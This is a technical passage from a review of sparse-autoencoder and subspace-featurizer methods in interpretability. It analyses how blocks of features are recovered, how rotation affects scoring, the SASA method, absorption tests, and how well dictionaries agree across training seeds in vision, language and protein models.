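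*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) addressed the same problem by using labeled objects in photographs to set up the blocks and guide training. For object categories left out of the guidance, the best single block detected 66% of the image crops containing the object. A vanilla featurizer trained with the same labels, but without the special setup, detected 59% at about the same false-positive rate. Providing blocks of the right size is evidently not enough to ensure that each feature is represented in a single block.

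The opposite mistake, merging several features into one block, hardly affects the score. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw up to three planted lines share one block. Suppose a three-dimensional block contains three perpendicular lines and nothing else leaks in. When the first line is active, each of the others is active in only 3/127, or 2.4%, of samples, so they rarely interfere. The block would score about 0.95 for each line, although it does not identify which line is present. Matching blocks to features one to one, with a penalty for surplus dimensions, would give an average of 0.11.

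### Curve detectors and their harmonics

Fel and colleagues also trained their featurizers on real vision models. For DINOv3, a large image model, they allowed blocks of up to 16 dimensions, but the average block effectively used only two to four. They expect language and video to need structures other than blocks.

Since the axes inside a block are arbitrary, its coordinates are not interpreted directly. The axes used instead come from running PCA on the block's contributions, and they are stable only if the variances along them differ. For example, in InceptionV1, an older image network, PCA can find several planes but not the axes inside them.

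InceptionV1 has a family of neurons that detect curves, each responding to a narrow range of orientations. The atoms of SAEs trained on the same network divide the orientations in a similar way, with fewer gaps. Fel and colleagues found a single 16-dimensional block that was active for curves at every orientation. They ran the network on synthetic curves rotated through 360 degrees and recorded the block's contribution m at each angle θ.

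Because θ returns to its starting point, m(θ) is a closed loop, and a Fourier series can split it into waves:

m(θ) = average + (a₁ cos θ + b₁ sin θ) + (a₂ cos 2θ + b₂ sin 2θ) + …

Each aᵢ and bᵢ is a direction in the block, so each pair of terms, called a harmonic, describes movement in a plane. During one full turn of the curve, the point in the first plane goes around once, the point in the second goes around twice, and so on. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Some of the neurons respond at two opposite orientations because, according to Fel and colleagues, they read the second harmonic, which has the same value when the curve is turned by 180 degrees.

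A Fourier series can describe any loop, even a noisy one, so the higher harmonics might have been an artifact. To check, Fel and colleagues kept the first harmonic of the block's input and replaced the rest with random noise of the same total strength. The second and third harmonics of the output then each had about 0.04% of the variance, hundreds of times less than in the real block.

Suppose the network treats all orientations alike, so that the similarity between m at two angles depends only on the difference between the angles. Each harmonic then traces a circle, and the planes of different harmonics are perpendicular. The planes are uniquely determined, because turning the curve by a given angle rotates points within the first plane by that angle, within the second by twice as much and within the third by three times as much. PCA can also find the planes, since their variances differ.

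The axes inside each plane still depend on where the researcher starts measuring θ. If the starting point moves by 15 degrees, the axes of the first three planes turn by 15, 30 and 45 degrees. Their matching scores are then 0.966, 0.866 and 0.707, an average of 0.846, even though the network and the planes have not changed.

Independent subspace analysis would not divide this block, because its planes are completely dependent. A point's position in the first plane determines the curve's orientation, which determines the point's position in every other plane. The division into planes comes from how the representation changes when the curve rotates.

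A builder who plants such a feature can therefore score the first three harmonics as one six-dimensional subspace or as three planes. Scoring them as one subspace gives full marks to a method that mixes directions from different harmonics, which is reasonable if the method returns only blocks. Scoring them as three planes tests whether a method has separated the harmonics, without penalizing it for how it rotates the axes within each plane. If the real loops are ellipses instead of circles, their long axes give each plane a preferred direction, so the rotation within each plane is no longer arbitrary.

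## A method that learns subspaces and was scored in two ways

Like the block-sparse featurizers of Fel and colleagues, Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders (SASA) treat a subspace as one unit. Dalili and Mahdavi posted the method in June 2026 and revised it in November. They tested it on language models, which have no planted subspaces to check the results against. Some of their scores use a block's coordinates one at a time, so they depend on the block's axes, while others use the block as a whole.

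### How many atoms it takes to cover a subspace

Dalili and Mahdavi give two reasons why ordinary SAEs split a subspace among many atoms, and one of them is purely geometric. Take a feature whose values fill a sphere of radius t in d dimensions (a circle if d = 2). Suppose an SAE may use at most k atoms for any one point, with k smaller than d, and has to come within a distance ε of every point. The number of atoms N then satisfies

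N ≥ C × (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where C doesn't depend on t or ε.

The proof compares areas. Any k atoms span a subspace, and the points of the sphere within ε of it form a thin band whose share of the sphere's area is at most proportional to (ε/t)^(d−k). N atoms give at most a constant times N^k such bands, which together must cover the sphere. So N^k × (ε/t)^(d−k) is at least some positive constant, and taking the k-th root gives the bound.

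For a circle and one atom at a time, the exponent is 1. If each atom can be used with either sign, N evenly spaced atoms leave an error of at most t × sin(90°/N), where t is the radius. An error of 10% of the radius takes 16 atoms, and 1% takes 158. For a six-dimensional feature and one atom at a time, the exponent is 5, so a tenfold reduction in the error multiplies the bound on the number of atoms by 100,000. With three atoms at a time, it multiplies the bound by only 10. With six at a time, six perpendicular atoms are enough to reach every point exactly.

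The bound therefore explains splitting only when the SAE has too few active atoms to use d of them for the feature. An SAE with 60 active atoms could easily use two for a circle.

### Why the penalty rejects the exact basis

The other reason is that splitting lowers the training loss, even when the SAE has the capacity for an exact basis. The loss here is half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients.

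Suppose the dictionary contains v₁ and v₂, an exact basis of a plane. The best code shortens each coordinate by λ, if both exceed λ. This leaves an error of size λ along each axis, so its total length is 1.414λ. Another atom is worth using if its dot product with that error exceeds λ. A copy of v₁ or v₂ only reaches λ, but an atom halfway between them reaches 1.414λ. Any other in-plane atom off the axes also has a dot product above λ, for points in its own quadrant.

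For example, suppose the circle has radius 1 and λ is 0.1. For the point at 45 degrees, the two axes need coefficients of 0.607 each, and the loss is 0.010 + 0.121 = 0.131. The diagonal atom alone needs a coefficient of 0.9, and the loss is 0.005 + 0.090 = 0.095. If the SAE reconstructs every point on the circle exactly, adding the diagonal atom lowers the average sum of coefficients from 1.27 to 1.16. The same penalty on coefficients led the toy model's SAEs to the diagonals of the square.

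Dalili and Mahdavi prove that such an atom lowers the average loss in any number of dimensions, if the feature is uniform on its sphere and λ is below t/√d. They also show that an exact basis with spare copies of its atoms is not a local minimum, because turning one copy slightly toward the diagonal lowers the loss. Bhalla and colleagues had given conditions under which a few atoms capture a shape, but had not explained why training so often reaches a different solution.

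The proof holds for every orthonormal basis of the plane, so it doesn't predict the orientation of the resulting fan of atoms. It also assumes that adding atoms has no downside, but in a real dictionary an atom used for a circle is unavailable for other features. A TopK SAE needn't have this penalty, so the covering bound is more relevant to it.

### Blocks and the recovery theorem

In SASA, block k has an encoder Eₖ, which turns an activation h into a short vector of coordinates Eₖh, and a decoder Dₖ, whose columns are the block's atoms. Like the vanilla block-sparse featurizer, SASA selects blocks by the norm of Eₖh. In the main GPT-2 runs, SASA had 2,048 blocks of six atoms and kept ten blocks per token, giving 60 active coordinates.

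The product Wₖ = DₖEₖ is the block's reconstruction map, which takes an activation directly to the block's contribution. Training minimizes the squared error plus λ times the sum of the nuclear norms of these maps. The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values, so a block that uses two dimensions at full strength has a norm of 2, and one that uses all six has a norm of 6. This penalty encourages a block to use no more dimensions than its feature needs, without penalizing each coordinate separately.

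The recovery theorem assumes that the data contain one feature, spread uniformly over a sphere of radius t in a d-dimensional subspace. Blocks have at least d coordinates, only one block can be active at a time, and λ is positive but small enough. Every global minimum of the objective then sends all inputs (apart from a set of probability zero) to the same block, whose map is

W = DE = (1 − λd/(2t²)) P

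where P is the projection onto the feature's subspace. All other blocks have a map of zero. W is therefore unique, except for which block has it. For a circle of radius 1 and λ = 0.1, the block returns a circle of radius 0.9 in exactly the right plane.

Splitting the circle between two blocks gives a higher loss than using one, because the loss counts both dimensions for each block. In this example, the loss is 0.19 with one block. It is at least 0.33 if one block takes the points nearer the first axis and another takes the points nearer the second.

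The theorem fixes W but not D and E. For any rotation Q,

(DQ)(QᵀE) = DE = W

The rotation changes the atoms and the coordinates, but not the reconstruction, the penalty or the choice of active blocks. The June version described the solution as unique up to the block's index and an orthogonal rotation. The revised statement about W is more accurate, because doubling an atom and halving the matching row of the encoder also leaves W unchanged. With a single feature, the same block can still be active for every input after this rescaling. In a full dictionary, the rescaling, unlike a rotation, would change the block's length and could change which blocks are active.

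Anyone scoring against a planted subspace should therefore compute the principal angles from W. If a block has more coordinates than the feature has dimensions, D alone may contain directions that the block never uses, and a penalty for surplus dimensions would wrongly count them.

The theorem doesn't cover several features at once, or a feature whose values are spread unevenly, such as seven separate weekdays. It also doesn't guarantee that training reaches the global minimum. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace doesn't provide interpretable coordinates within it.

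### First letters, scored by single coordinates

Their main interpretability test concerns absorption. Suppose an SAE has one atom for words that begin with S and another for snakes. The S atom may stay off for the word "snake" because the snake atom already encodes the first letter. *A is for Absorption* (2024) introduced a test for this failure and found that no SAE it examined identified first letters as well as a linear classifier trained on the activations.

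Dalili and Mahdavi ran the test as follows:

1. For each letter, find the direction in the activations that best identifies it, and the few SAE coordinates that best predict it (the main coordinates).
2. Collect the words for which the direction identifies the letter but the main coordinates miss it.
3. For each of these words, multiply every coordinate by the cosine between its atom and the letter's direction. Of the positive total, compute the share that comes from the top three coordinates outside the main ones.

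The average share was 11.3% for SASA, 21.7% for TopK and 25.3% for BatchTopK, a variant that limits the average number of active atoms instead of the number for each token. The June version had reported much lower shares in the same order: 4.6%, 11.4% and 19.2%.

All three steps depend on the axes inside a block. Suppose a block of six perpendicular atoms absorbs a letter, the block's output points along the letter's direction, and nothing else contributes. If one atom lies along that direction, its coordinate supplies 100% of the total. If the axes turn until all six atoms make the same angle with that direction, each coordinate supplies a sixth, and the top three supply 50%. The measured absorption halves, although the block's output hasn't changed. A stricter version of the test requires a single coordinate to supply at least 40%, so it would count this case before the rotation but miss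 it afterwards.

A rotation can also make the score worse. If a letter lies along one axis of a block, a single main coordinate may predict it well. If a rotation spreads the signal over six coordinates, predictions from only a few of them may miss more words. The test would then count the remaining coordinates as absorbing the letter, although they belong to the same block.

The 11.3% is therefore a score for the particular axes that training returned. The objective doesn't favor those axes over others, though the optimizer might, because it adjusts the step size of each parameter separately. SASA may well keep its lead after a rotation, but the test doesn't establish that. An evaluator could rotate the axes of each block at random several times and report the range of scores, or add up the coordinates' contributions within each block before computing the shares. The atoms of an ordinary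 SAE can't be rotated freely without changing its codes, so its scores don't need this check.

### Concept families, scored by whole groups

The revised paper adds two tests on families of concepts, such as the days of the week. One applies absorption to the whole family, and the other measures how well a few coordinates predict which member of the family is present.

| Test | SASA | Ordinary SAE | What the test scores | Can a rotation inside a block change it? |
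|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption (lower is better) | 11.3% | 21.7% (TopK), 25.3% (BatchTopK) | Single coordinates | Yes |
| Family absorption (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% | Whole blocks for SASA, single atoms for the SAE | No |
| Member prediction (higher is better) | 86.2% | 68.9% | Coordinates of units active on at least half of the family's examples | Not if the classifier receives every coordinate of a block |

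Family absorption avoids the problem of arbitrary axes, but it compares units of different sizes. A block can respond to Monday in one direction and to Thursday in another and still count as one unit. An SAE with a separate atom for each day would seem to have absorbed the family, even if those atoms identified every day perfectly.

A block doesn't cover more examples just by being active more often than a single atom. SASA keeps 10 of 2,048 blocks, and an SAE of the same total size would keep 60 of 12,288 atoms, so each block or atom is active on 0.49% of tokens on average. If atoms were active independently, at least one of six random atoms would be active on about 2.9% of tokens.

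The comparison is therefore a fair test of whether one unit of the dictionary represents the whole family. It is a much weaker test of whether the SAE has lost the family, because the evaluator has no information about which of the SAE's atoms belong together. A fairer test would first group the atoms by their activity, as Jerpelea and Ananthram did on planted features, and then score the groups.

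Member prediction is harder to defend as a comparison because it uses only units that are active on at least half of the family's examples. If the seven days are equally common, an atom for Monday alone is active on a seventh of the examples, so the test excludes all seven single-day atoms. The SAE's prediction then relies on atoms that respond to most days, which are the least useful for telling days apart. If Gupta and colleagues are right that the weekdays are seven discrete states, this rule excludes the best description of them.

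The axes matter less for this test, because a linear classifier that receives all six coordinates of a block can make the same predictions in any basis.

### What blocks cost

SASA reconstructs activations slightly less well than an SAE with the same number of active coordinates. In the June version's comparison on GPT-2, SASA explained 98.9% of the variance and TopK explained 99.3%, so SASA left over 50% more variance unexplained. This is probably because an SAE with 60 active coordinates can combine any 60 atoms, whereas SASA has to choose them in ten blocks of six. If a feature is a single line, SASA uses six coordinates for it when one would be enough.

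Dalili and Mahdavi also report an automatic explanation score, which measures how well a language model can describe what a unit responds to. SASA scored 0.833, slightly below BatchTopK (0.840) and about level with TopK (0.831).

Other comparisons used SAEs that other researchers had trained. SASA was trained on about half as many tokens, and on Mistral 7B its first-letter absorption was 18.3%, against 24.0% for the SAE. But the Mistral SAE used 285 active coordinates on average and SASA used 80, so the difference can't be attributed to blocks alone.

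Dalili and Mahdavi argue on theoretical grounds that SASA needs less data than a fan of atoms, because every atom in the fan has to receive some samples. The argument depends on the feature having many dimensions or the error being very small. For a circle in 768 dimensions and an error of 10% of the radius, their guarantee for SASA requires about 530,000 samples. If the 16 atoms in a fan are equally likely, about 90 samples would very probably include at least one for each. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one sample is too few to train an atom, but they don't show that SASA needs less data for a two-dimensional feature.

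### An earlier attempt with groups

Before SASA, Logan Riggs, Jannik Brinkmann and a member of the team that found the weekday circles tried to learn such features directly. *Negative Results on Group SAEs* describes their attempt.

They planted 1,600 ellipses in 200 dimensions, with an average of 16 active per sample, and trained two ordinary SAEs, one twice as large as the other. The atoms lay almost exactly in the planted planes, but the SAEs recovered only about half of the variance. The larger SAE had about twice as many atoms per plane, which is the splitting that Dalili and Mahdavi later explained.

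They then grouped the atoms in pairs and penalized the length of each pair's coefficients. Each pair settled in a single plane, but its two atoms became copies of each other. This lowers the penalty, because two identical atoms with coefficients of 0.5 produce the same output as one atom with a coefficient of 1, but the length is 0.707 instead of 1. An extra penalty made the atoms perpendicular, but several pairs still shared each plane, and the team never solved that problem. If the coefficients couldn't be negative, as in the team's ordinary SAEs, the problem had no complete solution, because one perpendicular pair can reach only a quarter of its plane.

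SASA's design addresses both failures. Its penalty depends only on W, so copying an atom doesn't reduce the penalty. Its coordinates can be negative, so one block can represent any point in the plane. Under the theorem's assumptions, adding a second block in the same plane increases the objective.

On GPT-2, the paired atoms often responded to several neighboring months, while ordinary atoms mostly responded to one. Both kinds of SAE still needed many atoms to span the months. The post calls it "not entirely clear how to measure success", because a group of related atoms might be a multidimensional feature or just several correlated lines. Circles such as the weekdays provide some ground truth, but the team knew of only a few.

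The same doubt applies to one of SASA's showcase results. A single block of six atoms in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons. Engels and colleagues had found 35 SAE atoms for days, months and years, so Dalili and Mahdavi present the block as a more compact representation of time. But they also found that 14 dimensions are needed to capture 90% of the variance in GPT-2's activations on prompts about time, so six can't capture all of it. The block may be one feature with several parts, or it may have merged several circles that a planted benchmark would count separately.

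## Comparing dictionaries from different training runs

Language models have no planted features, so researchers often check an SAE by training it again from a different random seed and matching the atoms of the two dictionaries by cosine similarity. An atom that appears in every run is unlikely to be an artifact of the initial weights. But this matching compares single directions, as the recovery scores do, so two runs that find the same plane with different axes can appear to disagree.

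### How many atoms return

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their seed. To match atoms between runs, they ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. An atom counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

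Two runs shared 42% of their atoms. For an SAE with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's atoms had no partner in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched atoms were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its closest available partner in another run had a cosine of 0.10 and responded to something else. Larger dictionaries and a larger number of active atoms reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE provides a useful decomposition, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

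Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, want researchers to report agreement between runs as a standard score. Their score, pairwise MCC, is the usual MCC with a second learned dictionary in place of the planted directions. They trained seven SAE designs with 16,384 atoms on Pythia-160M, using three seeds for each. TopK reached about 0.80, but they had picked each design's settings by this same score, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical one.

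Cosines varied widely around this average. The mean was 0.51 for matched pairs that were rarely active and 0.96 for the most active pairs. Song and colleagues also had a language model describe each atom and rate how similar the descriptions were within matched pairs. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, and pairs with the lowest cosines averaged 1.7.

An average cosine of 0.80 is compatible with an overlap of 42%, because the overlap counts only atoms that pass a cut-off in both the encoder and the decoder, and Paulo and Belrose used twice as many atoms. The two papers do disagree about which design is most stable. Song and colleagues found TopK more stable than the older design, which penalizes the sum of the coefficients, but Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) also found the older design more stable in *Unstable Features, Reproducible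 Subspaces*. At about the same sparsity, 81% of the older design's atoms returned in nearly every run, compared with 52% for TopK, although the older design reconstructed activations less well. Atoms that are almost never active may explain part of the conflict, because they lowered the older design's average in Song and colleagues' experiments.

### When agreement stands in for the truth

Song and colleagues checked pairwise MCC against planted one-dimensional features. In the simplest test, they planted 16 directions in eight dimensions, with three active in each sample. TopK SAEs with the correct number of atoms and of active atoms reached an MCC of 0.97 against the planted directions, and pairwise MCC between runs rose along with it during training. The older design ended at 0.63 on both measures, hardly better than the score of roughly 0.6 that 16 random directions would get in so small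 a space.

The two scores can move together because planted lines determine the dictionary if they occur in rich enough combinations. Song and colleagues rely on a theorem of this kind, which also requires that each activation have at most one code with the permitted number of active atoms. A feature that fills a plane can violate that requirement, because the same point has several codes if the dictionary has three atoms in the plane and may use two at a time.

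Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that the dictionaries of SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge, given enough data. The proof assumes that the training objective has a single best dictionary and that training finds it, but that dictionary need not be the planted one.

Agreement can therefore be higher or lower than recovery:

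| Two runs | MCC with the planted directions | Pairwise MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Both return the diagonals of a filled square | 0.707 | 1.000 |
| Both find the plane of an evenly filled circle, each with random axes | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 160 atoms for 80 planted lines | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 atoms for 800 planted lines | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The first two rows are calculations, and the last two are measurements by Song and colleagues. The square is the toy model of colors and shapes, where almost every SAE made the same mistake, so repeating the training would have made the wrong axes look reliable. In the third row, several atoms can match one planted line about equally well, and the one selected differs between runs. MCC also uses only the best 80 matches, while pairwise MCC includes all 160 atoms.

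For planted lines, low agreement between runs is more informative than high agreement. If two atoms, one from each run, both have a cosine of 0.95 with the same planted line, they are at most 36.4 degrees apart, so their cosine with each other is at least 0.80. A cosine below 0.80 therefore means that at least one run's atom has a cosine below 0.95 with the line. This reasoning fails for a circle because both runs can recover the plane exactly while their atoms differ by 45 degrees.

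Tests on planted lines can't reveal this problem. Even if Song and colleagues had planted circles and scored them by direction, the two scores might still have risen and fallen together, because a random choice of axes lowers both by the same amount. Song and colleagues do list agreement between subspaces as an alternative that may suit some purposes better.

### The case for equivalent bases

Several researchers have suggested that runs disagree because they describe the same subspaces differently. Paulo and Belrose raised this possibility for features that don't lie along a line, and Bhalla and colleagues expected it for shapes that have many equally good bases or tilings. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, interprets a mean matched cosine of about 0.35 as a sign of "different but equally valid decompositions".

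A low cosine alone doesn't support that reading, because unrelated dictionaries also have low cosines. If two runs returned exact perpendicular bases of the same subspaces, and signs were ignored, the mean cosine would be at least 1/√d. A mean of 0.35 would then require subspaces of about eight dimensions or more, which rules out circles because they span only two.

Circular features can't explain many of the failures at a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.7 either. That cut-off accepts angles of up to 45.6 degrees, and two orthogonal bases of a plane can always be paired to within 45 degrees if signs are ignored. If signs count, four evenly spaced atoms put every direction in the plane within 45 degrees of an atom. Rotation can therefore cause failures mainly in subspaces of three or more dimensions, or where a run has too few atoms to cover a plane.

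Gerasimov and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for shared subspaces. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each atom of one run had a match above 0.7 in the others. About 10% of atoms were unstable, meaning they had a match in at most 5% of the other runs. The unstable atoms occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, about 59–65% of the full space compared with 80–81%. The main directions of one run's unstable atoms also captured another run's unstable atoms nearly as well as that run's own main directions did.

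These subspaces are still very large. Two random subspaces that each fill 60% of a space have an expected overlap of 0.6, so some of the agreement comes from size alone. The unstable atoms also don't look much like axes of a circle. Many responded to word fragments, such as an initial "Tor", and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions.

To test whether shared subspaces could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 80 ordinary directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 directions that all lay in one plane. The atoms for the ordinary directions reappeared in nearly every run, but those for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Planting many directions in one plane is evidently enough to make atoms unstable. However, rotation within the plane can't fully explain the result. If each run's atoms had lain in the plane with gaps of at most 90 degrees between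 them, every one would have found a match at the usual cut-off of 0.7. Many atoms must therefore have pointed partly out of the plane, or the runs must have left wider gaps in it. Gerasimov and colleagues also note that their results don't prove that every unstable atom in a real model comes from a shared subspace.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that stable atoms in TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M tend to be more crowded than unstable ones, meaning they have closer neighbors in the dictionary. If you pick one stable and one unstable atom at random, the stable one is more crowded about 82% of the time. The researchers had expected the opposite, which would have been further evidence of rotation. They reasoned that different runs could choose different directions in a crowded region, while every run would have to find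 an isolated direction.

Crowding might make false matches easier, since there are more atoms nearby. Lim and colleagues therefore compared when the matched atoms were active. A stable atom's activity typically had a correlation of 0.90 with that of its best match, and 0.03 or less with that of its second-best match. Two fans that tiled the same circle at different offsets would produce a different pattern, because an atom in one fan would share its active points with two neighbors in the other. The stable atoms in crowded regions therefore seem to be the same in each run.

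The effect of more training also counts against equivalent bases as the main cause of disagreement between runs. If two bases fit the data equally well, more data won't make runs agree on one. But Ghosh and colleagues found that an SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of its atoms with one trained on 500 million, while an SAE trained on 50 million shared 29%. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the unstable share fall early in training and then level off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The instability that disappeared with training can't have come from exactly equivalent bases, though some of the remaining 8% could have.

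### A subspace test on a protein model

Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested the explanation directly in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* by comparing subspaces. Boltz-1 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. The SAEs came from three training runs with different seeds, and each had 2,048 atoms in a 384-dimensional space.

Five atoms were good candidates for a rotated basis because they responded to real biological features but had no close match in the other runs. Four responded to zinc-binding sites in proteins. The fifth responded to a histidine (one of the 20 amino acids) in a short sequence called the HRD motif, and detected nine of the 23 such motifs in the data. The five atoms' average cosines with their partners in the other two runs were only 0.21 to 0.41.

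For each atom, the test went as follows:

1. Record the atom's activity at each of 196,175 positions in a set of proteins.
2. In each run, find up to eight atoms whose activity correlates most strongly with that record, with a correlation of at least 0.15 in absolute value.
3. Compute the principal angles between the spans of these groups in the first run and in each of the others, and average the squared cosines.

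Every run received the same inputs, so the corresponding group could be found from the activity record without matching directions. The score in the last step is the projector overlap used earlier for planted planes.

Jedryszek and Crook first checked that the score behaved as it should. A rotated basis of the same plane scored 1.00, as did a rotated basis of a group of real atoms. Random subspaces of dimension d scored about d/384, or 0.02 for eight dimensions. They then used atoms that detect single amino acids as a comparison, since these tend to return across runs:

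| Groups compared across runs | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Amino-acid atoms, partners found by direction | 0.85 |
| Amino-acid atoms, groups found by activity | 0.36 |
| Atoms without a clear interpretation, groups found by activity | 0.23 (median 0.15) |
| The five zinc and HRD atoms, groups found by activity | 0.13 |

The five atoms did no better than uninterpretable atoms, so under this grouping, rotation within a shared subspace did not explain their instability.

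The score of 0.13 is above the random level, but it makes a shared plane unlikely. Two otherwise random eight-dimensional spans would score about 0.14 if they shared one direction exactly and about 0.26 if they shared a plane.

The grouping is the weakest part of the test. It lowered the amino-acid atoms' score from 0.85 to 0.36, so it evidently misses much of what the runs share. It also favors atoms that are active together, whereas atoms that tile a shape are active at different positions. Two atoms that are each active at 2% of positions, but never at the same one, have a correlation of −0.02, which is far too weak to group them. The test is therefore better at detecting a rotated set of axes than a shifted tiling.

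Jedryszek and Crook did not vary the group size or the correlation cut-off, so they rule out a shared span only for the grouping they used. They also warn that five atoms are too few to generalize from, and they studied only one layer of one model.

### What a rotation costs

Even when two runs find the same subspace, the choice of axes can matter to users of the dictionary. A rotation doesn't affect reconstruction or a probe that uses every coordinate, but it can weaken a probe that uses only one.

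Suppose a probe must separate two equally common classes whose means differ by two standard deviations along the first axis of a subspace, with Gaussian noise that is equal in all directions. A probe on the first coordinate is right 84% of the time. In two dimensions, rotating the axes by 45 degrees lowers the accuracy of the best single coordinate to 76%. In eight dimensions, a rotation can spread the difference evenly over all the coordinates, which lowers it to 64%. A probe on all the coordinates still gets 84% in each case.

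*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* found a similar pattern, though it didn't measure a rotation. The researchers repeatedly trained Pythia-160M on text generated by its previous version, and adjusted an SAE to each of five generations. The adjusted SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as SAEs for a control model trained on real text. Probes that used all the atoms also did about as well as the control, but probes limited to the best one, two or five atoms did worse, because the information had become less concentrated in single atoms. In a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, the researchers found no consistent loss after adjustment.

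The same distinction applies to edits. Suppose an evenly filled circle has two exact bases for its plane, one rotated 45 degrees from the other. Removing both coordinates has the same effect in either basis because it removes the whole plane. But removing only the first coordinate in one basis makes a different change from removing only its partner in the other. The mean squared difference between these two changes equals the mean squared size of either one.

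Low agreement between runs can therefore be a useful warning even when both runs have found the right plane, because a researcher who labels one atom, or publishes a method for removing it, needs the same atom to appear in other runs. The same low score is a false alarm for a researcher who probes or removes the whole plane. Recovery scores, by contrast, shouldn't penalize a method for missing axes that the data could not have revealed.

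A cut-off of 0.7 is much too lenient for edits to single atoms. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed atoms from two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and separately removed their partners from SAEs trained with other seeds. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two effects on the model's output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. None passed when Li shuffled the partners.

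Li correctly predicted the result for at least 96.6% of pairs by requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.96, which allows an angle of up to about 16 degrees, and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. The encoder also matters because two atoms can point the same way but respond to different parts of an image.
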